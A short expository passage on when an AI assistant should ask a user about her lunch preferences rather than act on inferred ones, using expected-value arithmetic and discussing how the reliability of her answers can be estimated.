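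Her past orders can make asking less worthwhile. Suppose the assistant infers from them an 80% chance that she will like the special, and skipping it is again an option. Ordering without asking is now worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. Asking is worth 10r − 3, so it is better than ordering without asking only if her answer is right more than 90% of the time. If the assistant is 95% sure, it shouldn't ask even if her answers are always right. This is reasonable if the 95% estimate is sound, but an assistant with the wrong choice rule can be very confident and wrong, and would then not ask the question that might correct it.

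Ana's choices aren't enough to determine r. Suppose the assistant asks her about a hundred specials, then lets her choose for herself each time, and her answers match her choices 90 times. If she always chooses what is best by her own preferences, her answers are right 90% of the time. But if a wish to look healthy affects both what she says and what she orders, her answers and choices could match just as often while her answers are right only half the time. At even odds, the assistant should ask in the first case but not in the second, even though the record is the same in both.

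Something other than this record has to supply r. For a dish that might contain an allergen, a medical test could show whether Ana is right that it would harm her. For most lunches, the assistant would have to assume that people usually know what they like to eat. That assumption seems safe enough for a dish she has eaten many times, but less safe for one she has never tried or a medical treatment she can only imagine.
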